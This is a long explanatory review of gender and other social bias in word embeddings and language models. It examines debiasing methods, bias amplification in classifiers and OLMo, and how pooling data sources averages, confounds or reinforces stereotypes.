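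Gonen and Goldberg tested this on the two teams' published vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, excluding words like "mother", and used a standard clustering program to sort the debiased vectors into two groups. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 such words to predict each word's original gender bias from its debiased vector, and tested it on 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias. Random guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests.

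| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

WEAT gave a similar result. When men's and women's first names replaced words like "he" and "she", their associations with career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts remained statistically significant in both embeddings.

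These experiments show that the information survives debiasing, but they cannot separate stereotype from subject matter. The words most biased towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any good embedding should place near each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for other reasons. The surviving information matters more in a system that learns from past decisions. Without ever using the word "she", a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring records can learn to mark down one stereotypically female word and then extend the penalty to that word's neighbours. The experiments show that debiased vectors contain the information such a classifier would need, although Gonen and Goldberg did not build one.

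### Removing more directions

If gender information is spread over many directions, one response is to keep removing directions until a classifier can no longer predict gender from the vectors. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls this iterative null-space projection. The procedure trains a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, to predict gender from the vectors. It then removes the component of every vector that the classifier used, leaving only the classifier's null space, the directions that don't affect its predictions. It repeats these steps with a new classifier trained on the remaining components.

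After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters no longer matched the original bias. Removing learned directions also worked better than removing directions taken from word pairs such as woman–man. With ten directions removed, a linear classifier scored 54.4% for the learned directions and 80.7% for those from word pairs. But a small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, and the correlation between a word's bias and its neighbours' bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

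The team also tested the method on a task close to recruitment, predicting which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography. For each profession, they measured the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how often the system correctly identifies people in that profession. For surgeons, this would be the share of female surgeons whom the system labels as surgeons minus the same share for male surgeons. When BERT, a 2018 language model, was used to represent the biographies, the method reduced the typical gap across professions from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

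Removing bias can reduce accuracy more when group and label are strongly correlated. In an experiment on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues arranged the training data so that African American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. Their method cut the gap in recognising sentiment from 0.45 to 0.15, but it also reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%.

Later work suggests that so many rounds may not be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed other relations between words less, although the repeated method had better WEAT scores. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed increasing numbers of principal components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first component accounted for about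 48% of the variation between gendered pairs, and removing it brought direct bias close to zero. Removing more made WEAT scores rise and fall irregularly, while words lost more and more of their original neighbours.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's test

Most of this research concerns gender in English. *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025) tested hard debiasing on more kinds of bias, because financial firms still use embeddings in chatbots and document search. It is a research note by staff at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, and does not necessarily represent the regulator's position. The study covered six embeddings. Three were ready-made tables of vectors (GloVe, word2vec and one from the software package spaCy), and three came from language models (BERT, SBERT and GPT-2). The researchers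 debiased each embedding for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another.

WEAT gave the most favourable results. The note reports ten tests on each of six embeddings, and the number that found a significant stereotype at the 5% level fell from 13 of the 60 before debiasing to four afterwards, with a fifth on the threshold. In word2vec, for example, the effect size linking social background to education fell from 1.063 to −0.074. One exception was SBERT, where the effect size linking age to responsibility rose from 0.911 to 1.107.

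Dwyer and colleagues were surprised to find no significant association of men with work and women with family. They suggest this was because they used words like "he" and "she", whereas Caliskan and colleagues had used names. But they may instead have tested for the opposite association, of women with work and men with family, because their word pairs mostly list the female word first. The effect sizes for GloVe and word2vec were about −0.55, with p-values above 0.99, which in a one-sided test points to a strong association in the direction not tested. If so, hard debiasing worked better than the note reports, because it brought both effects close to zero.

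An analogy test gave the opposite result. The researchers had each embedding complete 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to", and judged the answers themselves. Across the six embeddings, biased answers about gender fell from 15 to 14 after debiasing, but those about ethnicity rose from 10 to 32 and those about disability from 28 to 78. Nonsensical answers also increased, from 33 to 66 of the 95 for GloVe and from 4 to 35 for SBERT. Debiased GPT-2 completed every analogy about men and women with "uncle", and debiased spaCy completed ten of the 15 about rich and poor with "unemployed". The researchers counted some answers like these as biased, so part of the apparent increase in bias is damage to the vectors.

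The choice of word pairs may explain much of that damage. "He" and "she" differ in little except gender, but the pairs for other characteristics included "migrant" and "citizen", and "professional" and "labourer", which differ in several ways. Outside GPT-2, no estimated direction explained more than 40% of the variation between its pairs. Debiasing six times in a row may have added to the damage, but the researchers did not test other orders or compare the result with debiasing for a single characteristic.

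They also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classifier experiment with a simpler classifier, which labels each word by its five nearest neighbours. This classifier recovered the original gender bias of debiased GloVe words with 92% accuracy, and was over 77% accurate for every embedding and characteristic. Hard debiasing had reduced direct bias to almost nothing in most of these embeddings, as it is designed to do.

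### From vectors to tasks

Debiasing an embedding helps applicants or customers only if the system built on it treats them more fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT, an intrinsic measure of bias in the embedding itself, predicts bias in the systems that use it. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and made them more or less biased in two ways, by removing selected sentences from the corpus before training and by moving chosen words closer together or further apart afterwards. They then trained a system on each set of vectors and measured how much its performance differed between groups. The tasks were coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

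Across hundreds of models, no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in task performance held across tasks and methods. The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, lower WEAT scores accompanied smaller gaps in how much abuse the system caught when the team edited the vectors, but larger gaps when it edited the corpus. In Spanish, there was no consistent positive relationship for either gender or migrants.

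Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected hard debiasing, which they did not test, to lower WEAT scores without changing bias in tasks, because it leaves words among their old neighbours. Zhao and colleagues found that hard debiasing halved the gap in coreference, which contradicts that expectation for at least one task. However, coreference is a favourable case, because the system has to connect a pronoun to an occupation, and that is almost exactly the association that hard debiasing removes.

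Part of the mismatch between measures comes from the words they use. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT lists drawn from the task data. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, while those for hate speech detection stayed near zero. Computing an intrinsic measure on a different dataset can also remove a correlation. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task no longer did after this change (r² = 0.025).

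To judge whether a system is fair, a developer therefore has to measure how the finished system treats each group, because debiasing its vectors and checking their WEAT score is not enough. Even in coreference, where the two measures agree best, the 2024 study found that with vectors that had a WEAT score of 0, F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and reversed sentences.

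## How a model becomes more biased than its data

A model can be more biased than the text or images it learned from. To show this, researchers have to measure bias in the data and in the model's output on the same scale. The best-known attempts come from image recognition, where systems label a photograph with an activity or an object, and often with the gender of the person in it. These labels are easy to compare with those in the training data.

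### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. They gave each activity a bias score, which is the female share again, counted in images:

b(activity, woman) = images with a woman ÷ (images with a woman + images with a man).

Women were doing the cooking in 67% of the training images of cooking. When the trained system labelled new photographs, women made up 84% of the people it labelled as cooking, so cooking had an amplification of 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The score for a whole dataset averages these differences, each taken for the gender that held the majority in training:

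mean amplification = average of [b(predictions) − b(training data)].

Mean amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities in imSitu and 0.036 across 66 kinds of object in a second collection, MS-COCO. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but those in which one gender already accounted for more than 70% of the images averaged 0.072. Men made up 88% of the people "tuning" something in the training data and 100% in the model's predictions.

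*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can get the direction of a stereotype wrong. Of the MS-COCO images that show a man or a woman, 71% show men, but among those with ovens the share is only 56%, so ovens are associated with women. The measure still counts ovens as a male object, because men appear in more than half of the oven images. When the system exaggerated the link between ovens and women, the measure therefore recorded a fall in bias.

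It also merges two different errors. Men appeared in 70% of the training images with keyboards and in 83% of the images where the system predicted one. The system's mistake was to label too many people as men when a keyboard was present (78%, against a true 70%). The rise to 83% could be misread as the system predicting keyboards too often in images of men, but it predicted them too rarely (in 0.20% of those images, against a true 0.32%).

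Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed two separate scores:

group → label: Δ = P(predicted label | true group) − P(true label | true group)

label → group: Δ = P(predicted group | true label) − P(true group | true label).

If a group and a label occur together less often than chance in the training data, the score uses −Δ, so exaggerating the gap always counts as positive. Each score is the average over all pairs of group and label. Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a dataset are painting, and a system labels 36 of the women and 4 of the men as painting. Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for women and 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 for men. The value for men becomes +0.15 because painting is rarer among men, so the group → label score is the average of the two values, 0.15.

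The two directions of amplification cause different harms. A story generator that makes too many of its nurses women amplifies bias from label to group. A screening program that underrates female engineers amplifies it from group to label, which can deny someone a job. If a developer stops a system from predicting gender, the first kind of amplification disappears, but the second may remain.

Most of the amplification in the MS-COCO system came from a slight general tendency to label people as men, which raises the score because most of the objects appear more often with men in the training data. The system labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for labelling someone a man until the overall share was right, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues,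 which holds the gender split for each object close to its training value, had reduced it only to 0.021.

Text poses a further difficulty, because a sentence with a missing word often has no correct answer to compare with the model's. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then scored the same answers against several baselines. The label → group score was 0.137 when the baseline was an even split of "he" and "she", and 0.037 when it was counts from English Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data. There was no amplification relative to US employment figures. Only the Wikipedia comparison comes close to testing whether the model was more biased than its training data.

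### Choosing the likelier answer

The simplest cause of amplification is decoding, the rule that turns a model's probabilities into words. It can amplify bias even when the model has learned the probabilities in its training text exactly. Suppose "he" fills a certain gap 60 times in 100 in that text and "she" fills it 40 times. A model that has learned these probabilities will write "he" every time if it always picks the most likely word, but it will keep the 60–40 split if it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

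Most chatbots work somewhere in between, with a setting called temperature (T). The formula is the one that developers use to weight the sources in a mixture: raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale. A T below 1 favours the likelier word. At T = 0.5 the share of "he" is

0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 0.69.

| Share of "he" in the training text | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
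|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Classifiers usually have no such setting and give the most likely label, because this maximizes accuracy. If two labels occur 60% and 40% of the time and the input doesn't help tell them apart, always choosing the more common one is right 60% of the time, while choosing each in proportion to its frequency is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training for accuracy therefore rewards amplifying the imbalance in the data.

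*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures this effect as the share of cases that a classifier puts in a class minus the share that belong there. It shows that a classifier can't remove all of this excess without losing accuracy whenever the input is a weaker guide to a case's class than the classes' relative sizes are. If two classes have features that follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, and the larger class holds 75% of cases, the paper's formula implies that the most accurate possible classifier puts about 99% of cases in the larger class. In a real dataset on drug consumption, where the larger class held 78% of people, a standard classifier overpredicted that class by 12 percentage points.

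Although this measure doesn't refer to social groups, it describes social bias when the class is itself a gender, as with a pronoun, or when most of the classifier's errors come from one group.

### Weak cues and easily recognised groups

Leino and colleagues found that a trained classifier can predict one class too often even when two classes are equally common. The best possible classifier would not do this, even though it always chooses the likelier class. They generated artificial data with two equally common classes, one strong feature pointing to each, and many weak features that all pointed to the same class. A weak feature predicts the class only slightly better than chance. When gradient descent, the standard training method, had few examples to learn from, it gave the weak features too much weight. Each error was small, but they all favored the same class, so the classifier predicted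 that class too often. This bias grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew from 100 examples to 1,000.

In text, dozens of words, such as "caring" or "volunteer", might be slightly more common in nurses' biographies than in surgeons'. If a program that sorts biographies into the two occupations gives all of these words too much weight, it will classify a surgeon whose biography contains several of them as a nurse. If the words are also more common in women's biographies, this mistake will mainly affect female surgeons. (This example is an extrapolation, since Leino and colleagues did not test occupations.) Unlike the unavoidable kind, this excess bias can be removed without any loss of accuracy. In a network that predicted whether people would call a face "attractive", removing the overweighted features eliminated 95% of the excess.

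More data does not always help, however. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments on small photographs of everyday objects. They randomly divided the types of object into two classes and turned some of the photographs into negatives, which stood in for a social group. By making more negatives in one class than in the other, they controlled exactly how strongly group correlated with class. They then measured how much models amplified this correlation when predicting a photograph's class.

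As Hall and colleagues increased the training set from a tenth of the images to all of them, accuracy rose steadily, while amplification first rose, then fell. They suggest that a network trained on very few images memorises accidental details and never learns the bias, so it has nothing to amplify. Once the training set passes a certain size, extra images help the network learn the real differences between the classes, and amplification declines, as Leino and colleagues found. Small and large networks both amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones.

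The bias in a network's predictions depended largely on how easy the group was to recognise. In another experiment, each image was a blend of two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. The network's predictions were less biased than the data when the class was easier to make out, and more biased when the group was much easier to make out. During training, networks that could recognise the group easily relied on it at first, then used it less as they learned to recognise the objects.

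This result is worrying for recruitment, because it is easier to tell a person's gender from a name or pronoun than to judge their ability from a page of text. But the experiments covered only image tasks with two classes and two groups, and Hall and colleagues list language modelling among the subjects that still need study.

### From Dolma to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues made the fullest comparison of a language model's training data with its output, using the Dolma corpus and OLMo 7B. They wrote 23 prompts, some neutral, some flattering ("The highly capable [occupation] works") and some unflattering, and combined them with 220 occupations and four decoding settings. They generated 50 responses to each combination from the base model and from each of two tuned versions, over 3 million responses in total. They counted a response as female if all its gendered words were female and as male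 if all were male, and discarded the rest.

Each occupation's score is the distance of its female share from one half, so 0 means an even split and 0.5 means only one gender appears.

| | Average stereotype score | Average change in female share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT (fine-tuned) | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (also trained on preferences) | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

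A score of 0.25 corresponds to a 75–25 split and a score of 0.35 to an 85–15 split. Dolma leaned male for most occupations, and the base model leaned further the same way. Women's share fell most in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and in installation and repair (14.1 points).

The last row is misleading on its own because the stereotype score ignores direction. Instruct has the same score as Dolma, but it over-represented women in most occupations. The old pattern also remained visible, as Instruct raised the female share by 47 points in computing and mathematics but by only 10 in construction.

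The tuning data explain part of this. Gendered words near occupations were 61% male in the fine-tuning examples, a more even split than in Dolma, which is consistent with the move towards balance. But mostly male examples cannot explain a female majority. The preference data pair a better response with a worse one, and the worse responses were more heavily male, so Thaler and colleagues suggest that training against them may have pushed the model past an even split. Gadhia and colleagues also found that the fine-tuning data of a later OLMo model did not account for its rise in female characters.

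Decoding cannot be the main cause of the base model's extra male lean. Thaler and colleagues found amplification in all four decoding settings, including plain sampling at T = 1, which adds no amplification of its own. The other settings sampled at T = 0.7, from only the 40 most likely tokens, or from only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Decoding and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation in female share.

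Decoding can still do harm despite the 3% figure, because that is a share of a large total, most of which is variation between occupations. If female shares had a standard deviation of 20 points, a factor that explained 3% of the variation could typically move them by three or four points. Gadhia and colleagues found a clearer effect using temperatures from 0.2 to 1. Their estimate implies that the odds of a female character were about 60% lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest. A low temperature exaggerates whichever gender is likelier, and their model over-represented women relative to the workforce in most occupations.

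A more serious problem is that Thaler and colleagues counted gender differently in the corpus and in the output. In Dolma they counted individual words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. In the output they counted whole responses and threw out the mixed ones. If every response had two gendered words, each with an independent 75% chance of being male, both words would be male in 56.25% of responses and both female in 6.25%. After the mixed responses were thrown out, 90% of the rest would be male, although the chance for each word was still 75%. Real pronouns in a short text usually refer to the same person and agree with one another, so the true distortion must be smaller. But this rule could still produce a rise as large as the reported one, from a 75–25 split to an 85–15 one. Applying the same rule to Dolma's documents would have shown whether the counting method caused the rise.

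The base model's prompts also made the worker the subject of the sentence, whereas a gendered word near an occupation in Dolma may refer to someone else. This too could make the link between gender and occupation look weaker in the corpus than in the output. The tuned models received different prompts from the base model, mostly requests to describe a particular person, so the effect of tuning is mixed with the effect of the prompts. The close match between Dolma and the base model is well supported, but the claim that the model amplified Dolma's bias is plausible but less certain.

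### Does the bias come from the model or the data?

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, attributing most of one model's bias to the model itself. ClinicalBERT is BERT trained further on notes from a US hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "black female" or "white male", and hid a word such as "refused" or "agreed". Soetan compared the probability that ClinicalBERT gave the hidden word under each description with the probability it gave for a white man, then checked whether the word appeared more or less often in the notes of patients of that race than in those of white patients.

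In 21 of 32 comparisons, the model's difference was the reverse of the difference in the notes. For Black patients, this happened in 12 of 15 comparisons. The word "requested", for example, appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in white patients', yet the model gave it a lower probability when the sentence described a Black patient. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of the bias and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

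The probes cannot establish amplification. A model amplifies a bias when its own bias has the same direction as the data's but is stronger, and the audit measures only direction. Under the audit, a model that doubled an association in the notes would count as reflecting them, while one that reversed an association would count as amplifying it, even if the reversal was favourable. For example, "refused" is about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in white patients', but the model made it less likely for Black women, so it did not exaggerate the notes' link between Black patients and refusal.

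The count of 21 is also weak evidence of any pattern. If the model's differences were unrelated to the notes, each comparison would have about an even chance of disagreeing, and 21 or more of the 32 would disagree about 5.5% of the time. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, which they are not, since results for Black men and Black women share the same word frequencies. Soetan names only 17 significant differences, and the detailed comparison with the notes includes words such as "cooperative" and "compliance", for which the audit lists no significant difference.

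The word frequencies also appear to come from small samples. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which is equivalent to one occurrence in about 2,100 tokens. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 tokens. If so, "agreed" occurred seven times in Black patients' notes, at a rate of 5.38 compared with 5.17 for white patients. One fewer occurrence would have reversed the comparison and turned two of the contradictions into agreements. For "compliance", the audit gives two sets of rates that support opposite conclusions.

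Even with a larger sample, the comparison would be mismatched, because Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, while ClinicalBERT learned from the words of the notes. If a note never mentions that its patient is Black, the model cannot learn from it to connect "refused" with the phrase "black female". Soetan acknowledges that such phrases may be rare in the notes and that overall word frequencies ignore context. A fair baseline would count the words that follow explicit descriptions of race in similar sentences, but the notes may contain too few such sentences. The audit does show that the model's predictions shift when the description changes, which is a reason to check any medical software built on it.

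Much larger counts suggest that the bias comes from the data. LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in these images, using a program trained on images for which other models had mostly agreed on the label. In a check on 648 images, the program never labelled someone a man when human annotators considered them a woman, or the reverse, but it sometimes assigned a gender when the annotators found it unclear.

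Girrbach and colleagues then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories of people. A straight-line fit from these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the collection: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The rest could come from indirect associations, labelling errors, chance or the models themselves.

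A model can amplify the bias in its data even when the data predict the model's bias well. If the data lean towards men by 10 points for one occupation and 20 for another, and the model leans by 15 and 30, a straight line predicts the model's bias perfectly even though the model has increased each lean by half. The LAION result shows that much of the pattern of bias comes from the data. The slope of the line, rather than how well it fits, shows whether the models strengthened that pattern.

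Language models show a similar link with their training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models saved at successive points in training on pairs of sentences, only one of which fitted a stereotype, such as "lazy" or "diligent" Italians. They used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more strongly the training corpus associated the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. In a small OLMo 2 model, this difference had no correlation with the model's preferences before training. A positive correlation appeared within the first 2,000 steps and then levelled off, and post-training largely preserved it. The preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining.

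The rest may not all come from a model's design, because the same study found that randomness in training also affects bias scores. It compared ten copies of another small model, Pythia 410M, trained on the same data with the same settings but different random numbers. Their overall scores on one set of sentences varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.

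## The arithmetic of pooling biased sources

Pooled text is guaranteed to be no more biased than its worst source only if each group has the same share of the text in every source. Pooling then averages the sources' biases. In real corpora, these shares often differ. Some systems also combine sources after training, which involves different arithmetic.

### Averaging and cancelling

Suppose researchers count how often sentences about two groups, X and Y, are negative in tone, and take the difference between the two rates as the bias of a corpus. If X accounts for the same share of these sentences in every source, then

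pooled gap = k₁ × gap₁ + k₂ × gap₂ + … + kₙ × gapₙ,

where each k is the fraction of the pooled sentences that come from that source. An average always lies between the smallest and the largest of its parts. The table shows an invented example with two corpora of equal size.

| | Negative about X | Negative about Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Forum | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
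| Pooled | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The pooled gap is exactly the average, so this combination does not compound the bias in either sense.

Opposite biases of equal size cancel when the sources are pooled in equal parts. If 20% of the forum's sentences about X and 30% of those about Y were negative, its gap would be −10 points, and the pooled rates would both be 25%. With three parts news to one part forum, a gap of 5 points would remain.

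A model trained on balanced text may still learn both biases and reproduce each in its own setting, one when it continues a news story and the other when it continues a forum post. To do this, it must be able to tell the sources apart, which language models do well. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 98% of the time for six sources as different as program code and Wikipedia, and 75% of the time for three similar collections of web pages, where guessing would score 33%. They did not test whether models keep social biases separate in this way. Mixing corpora had a benefit in their experiments, where a model trained on equal parts of seven web corpora predicted text from two outside collections better than any model trained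 on the same amount of text from one corpus.

The averaging rule also applies only to rates in the text, and it may not hold for a system that turns those rates into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 60% of sentences about X and 55% of those about Y are negative in a news corpus, while the rates are 45% and 35% in an equally large forum corpus. A classifier that knows only the group and always picks the more likely label would call every sentence negative after training on the news corpus and none negative after training on the forum corpus, so it would treat the two groups alike in both cases. The pooled rates are 52.5% and 45%, so after training on both corpora it would call every sentence about X negative and none about Y.

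### Source confounding

The averaging rule fails when sources differ in how much text they contain about each group. Suppose corpus A has 800 sentences about X and 200 about Y, and 60% of the sentences about each group are negative. Corpus B has 200 sentences about X and 800 about Y, and 20% of the sentences about each group are negative.

| | Sentences about X | Negative | Sentences about Y | Negative |
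|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Corpus B | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

The gap in tone between groups is zero in each corpus but 24 points in the pooled text, so this is compounding in the strong sense. It is an example of source confounding, a false link between a group and a label that appears in pooled data because both vary with the source.

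Corpus A might be crime reporting and corpus B travel writing. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a training corpus built from 22 sources, suggests that subject matter has a similar effect. It found that words near phrases such as "asian man" were negative on average for every racial group studied, possibly because news articles often describe suspects this way.

A more general formula covers sources with any mix of groups. Let aᵢ be the fraction of all sentences about X that come from source i, and bᵢ the same fraction for Y. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the rates of negative sentences about each group in that source. Then

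pooled gap = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)yᵢ.

The sum containing xᵢ − yᵢ is an average of the gaps inside the sources. The sum containing aᵢ − bᵢ is the confounding, which disappears if each source supplies the same fraction of one group's sentences as of the other's, or if yᵢ is the same in every source. In the example, the gaps inside the sources contribute nothing and the confounding contributes 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24.

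Confounding can even reverse a bias. If only 55% of the sentences about X in corpus A were negative, and 15% in corpus B, X would have a lower negative rate than Y in both corpora. But the pooled rate for X would be 47%, still far above the 28% for Y. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group of data disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Pooling can also hide bias, so equal rates in pooled text do not show that the sources are unbiased.

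Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give a formula for how a text classifier picks up a false link of this kind:

P(label | cue) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | cue),

where the sum runs over the sources and the cue is any feature of the text that has no bearing of its own on the label. In the example, the cue is a mention of X. Corpus A supplies 80% of these mentions, so the probability of a negative tone is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, the pooled rate. The group is a clue to the source, and the source is a clue to the tone. A long passage in a distinctive style would already reveal its source, leaving the group with little to add, so this kind of bias should be strongest when a model has only a short prompt to go on.

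Real sources can differ this much in their labels. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied medical notes from two institutions. At one, 41.1% of the notes on chronic pain patients recorded drug abuse. At the other, 19.8% of the intensive-care notes did. The difference probably reflects how researchers selected the notes rather than how common drug abuse was at each place.

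One remedy is to balance the data by dropping 600 sentences about X from corpus A and 600 about Y from corpus B. This leaves 200 sentences per group in each corpus and makes both pooled rates 40%, but it discards 1,200 of the 2,000 sentences. Another remedy, backdoor adjustment, keeps all the data. The developer trains the classifier with the source as an extra input. For each new text, the classifier makes one prediction per source and averages them, weighting each by its source's overall share of the data and ignoring any clues in the text about where it came from. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 for both groups.

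Ding and colleagues tested the adjustment by changing, after training, how the drug abuse cases were divided between the institutions. When far more of the cases came from the intensive-care notes than before, the adjustment raised a detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.04 to 0.06. When more came from the pain patients, it lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02.

Tan and colleagues found that balancing the sources worked better than more complicated methods when they trained classifiers on medical notes and on hate speech. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this pattern. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever group a system handles worst, averaged 0.57 with ordinary training and 0.65 after the team dropped data to balance the sources. None of the 15 more complicated methods averaged above 0.62.

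### When biases multiply

Pooling text adds up counts, which is why it averages rates. For biases to multiply, a system has to treat each source as a new piece of evidence. Suppose an assistant reads five web pages to judge whether an unnamed engineer is a man, and each page suggests odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the starting odds are even and the pages are independent evidence, probability theory says to multiply:

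1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 7.6,

so the odds become 7.6 to 1, or 88%. But if all five pages repeat the same original report, together they justify only 1.5 to 1. The extra 28 percentage points come from counting one report five times. If the pages share a source but each adds some information of its own, the right answer lies somewhere between 60% and 88%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) constructs cases of this kind, with exact correct answers, as a test for language models.

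Training corpora overlap heavily. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten corpora, found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, a large training corpus, came from another called C4. But this overlap does not multiply the odds. Five copies of a text in which 60% of the engineers are men still contain 60% men, although the copies give that text more weight against other sources. Literal multiplication is therefore a risk mainly for systems that combine evidence after training, such as an assistant that searches the web or a program that polls several models. (Selection rates also multiply over successive hiring steps, but that is a separate mechanism.)

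Polling several models provides less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design.

The 88% figure assumes a system that ignores overlap completely. Most of the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) seemed to account for shared sources at least partly. The study also found that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches an answer they already treat as plausible. A stereotyped claim is likely to be such an error, so overlapping sources may be more persuasive when they repeat a stereotype than an arbitrary mistake.

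### A tilt that all sources share

Averaging reduces the biases that differ from source to source, but not the bias that all sources share. Suppose every source has a common bias of 0.1, plus a bias of its own that varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging n sources divides that standard deviation by √n and leaves the common bias at 0.1. The last column of the table assumes the individual biases follow a bell curve.

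| Sources | Common bias | Remaining variation | Ratio | Chance that the average leans towards the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 84% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 98% |

Pooling makes the stereotype more consistent but not larger, which can still matter to the people affected. If every employer used a system trained on one source, about three in ten systems would lean against the stereotype, and an applicant marked down by one employer's system might do better elsewhere. If every employer's system were trained on a different set of 16 sources, only about one in 50 would lean against it.

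A bias can also seem to compound when it has only become more consistent. A significance test compares the size of a bias with the variation around it, so pooled text can produce a stronger result without a larger bias. WEAT effect sizes may rise for a related reason, since the vectors of rare words are less noisy in a larger corpus. Studies comparing pooled and single sources should therefore report the raw gap as well as a standardised score.

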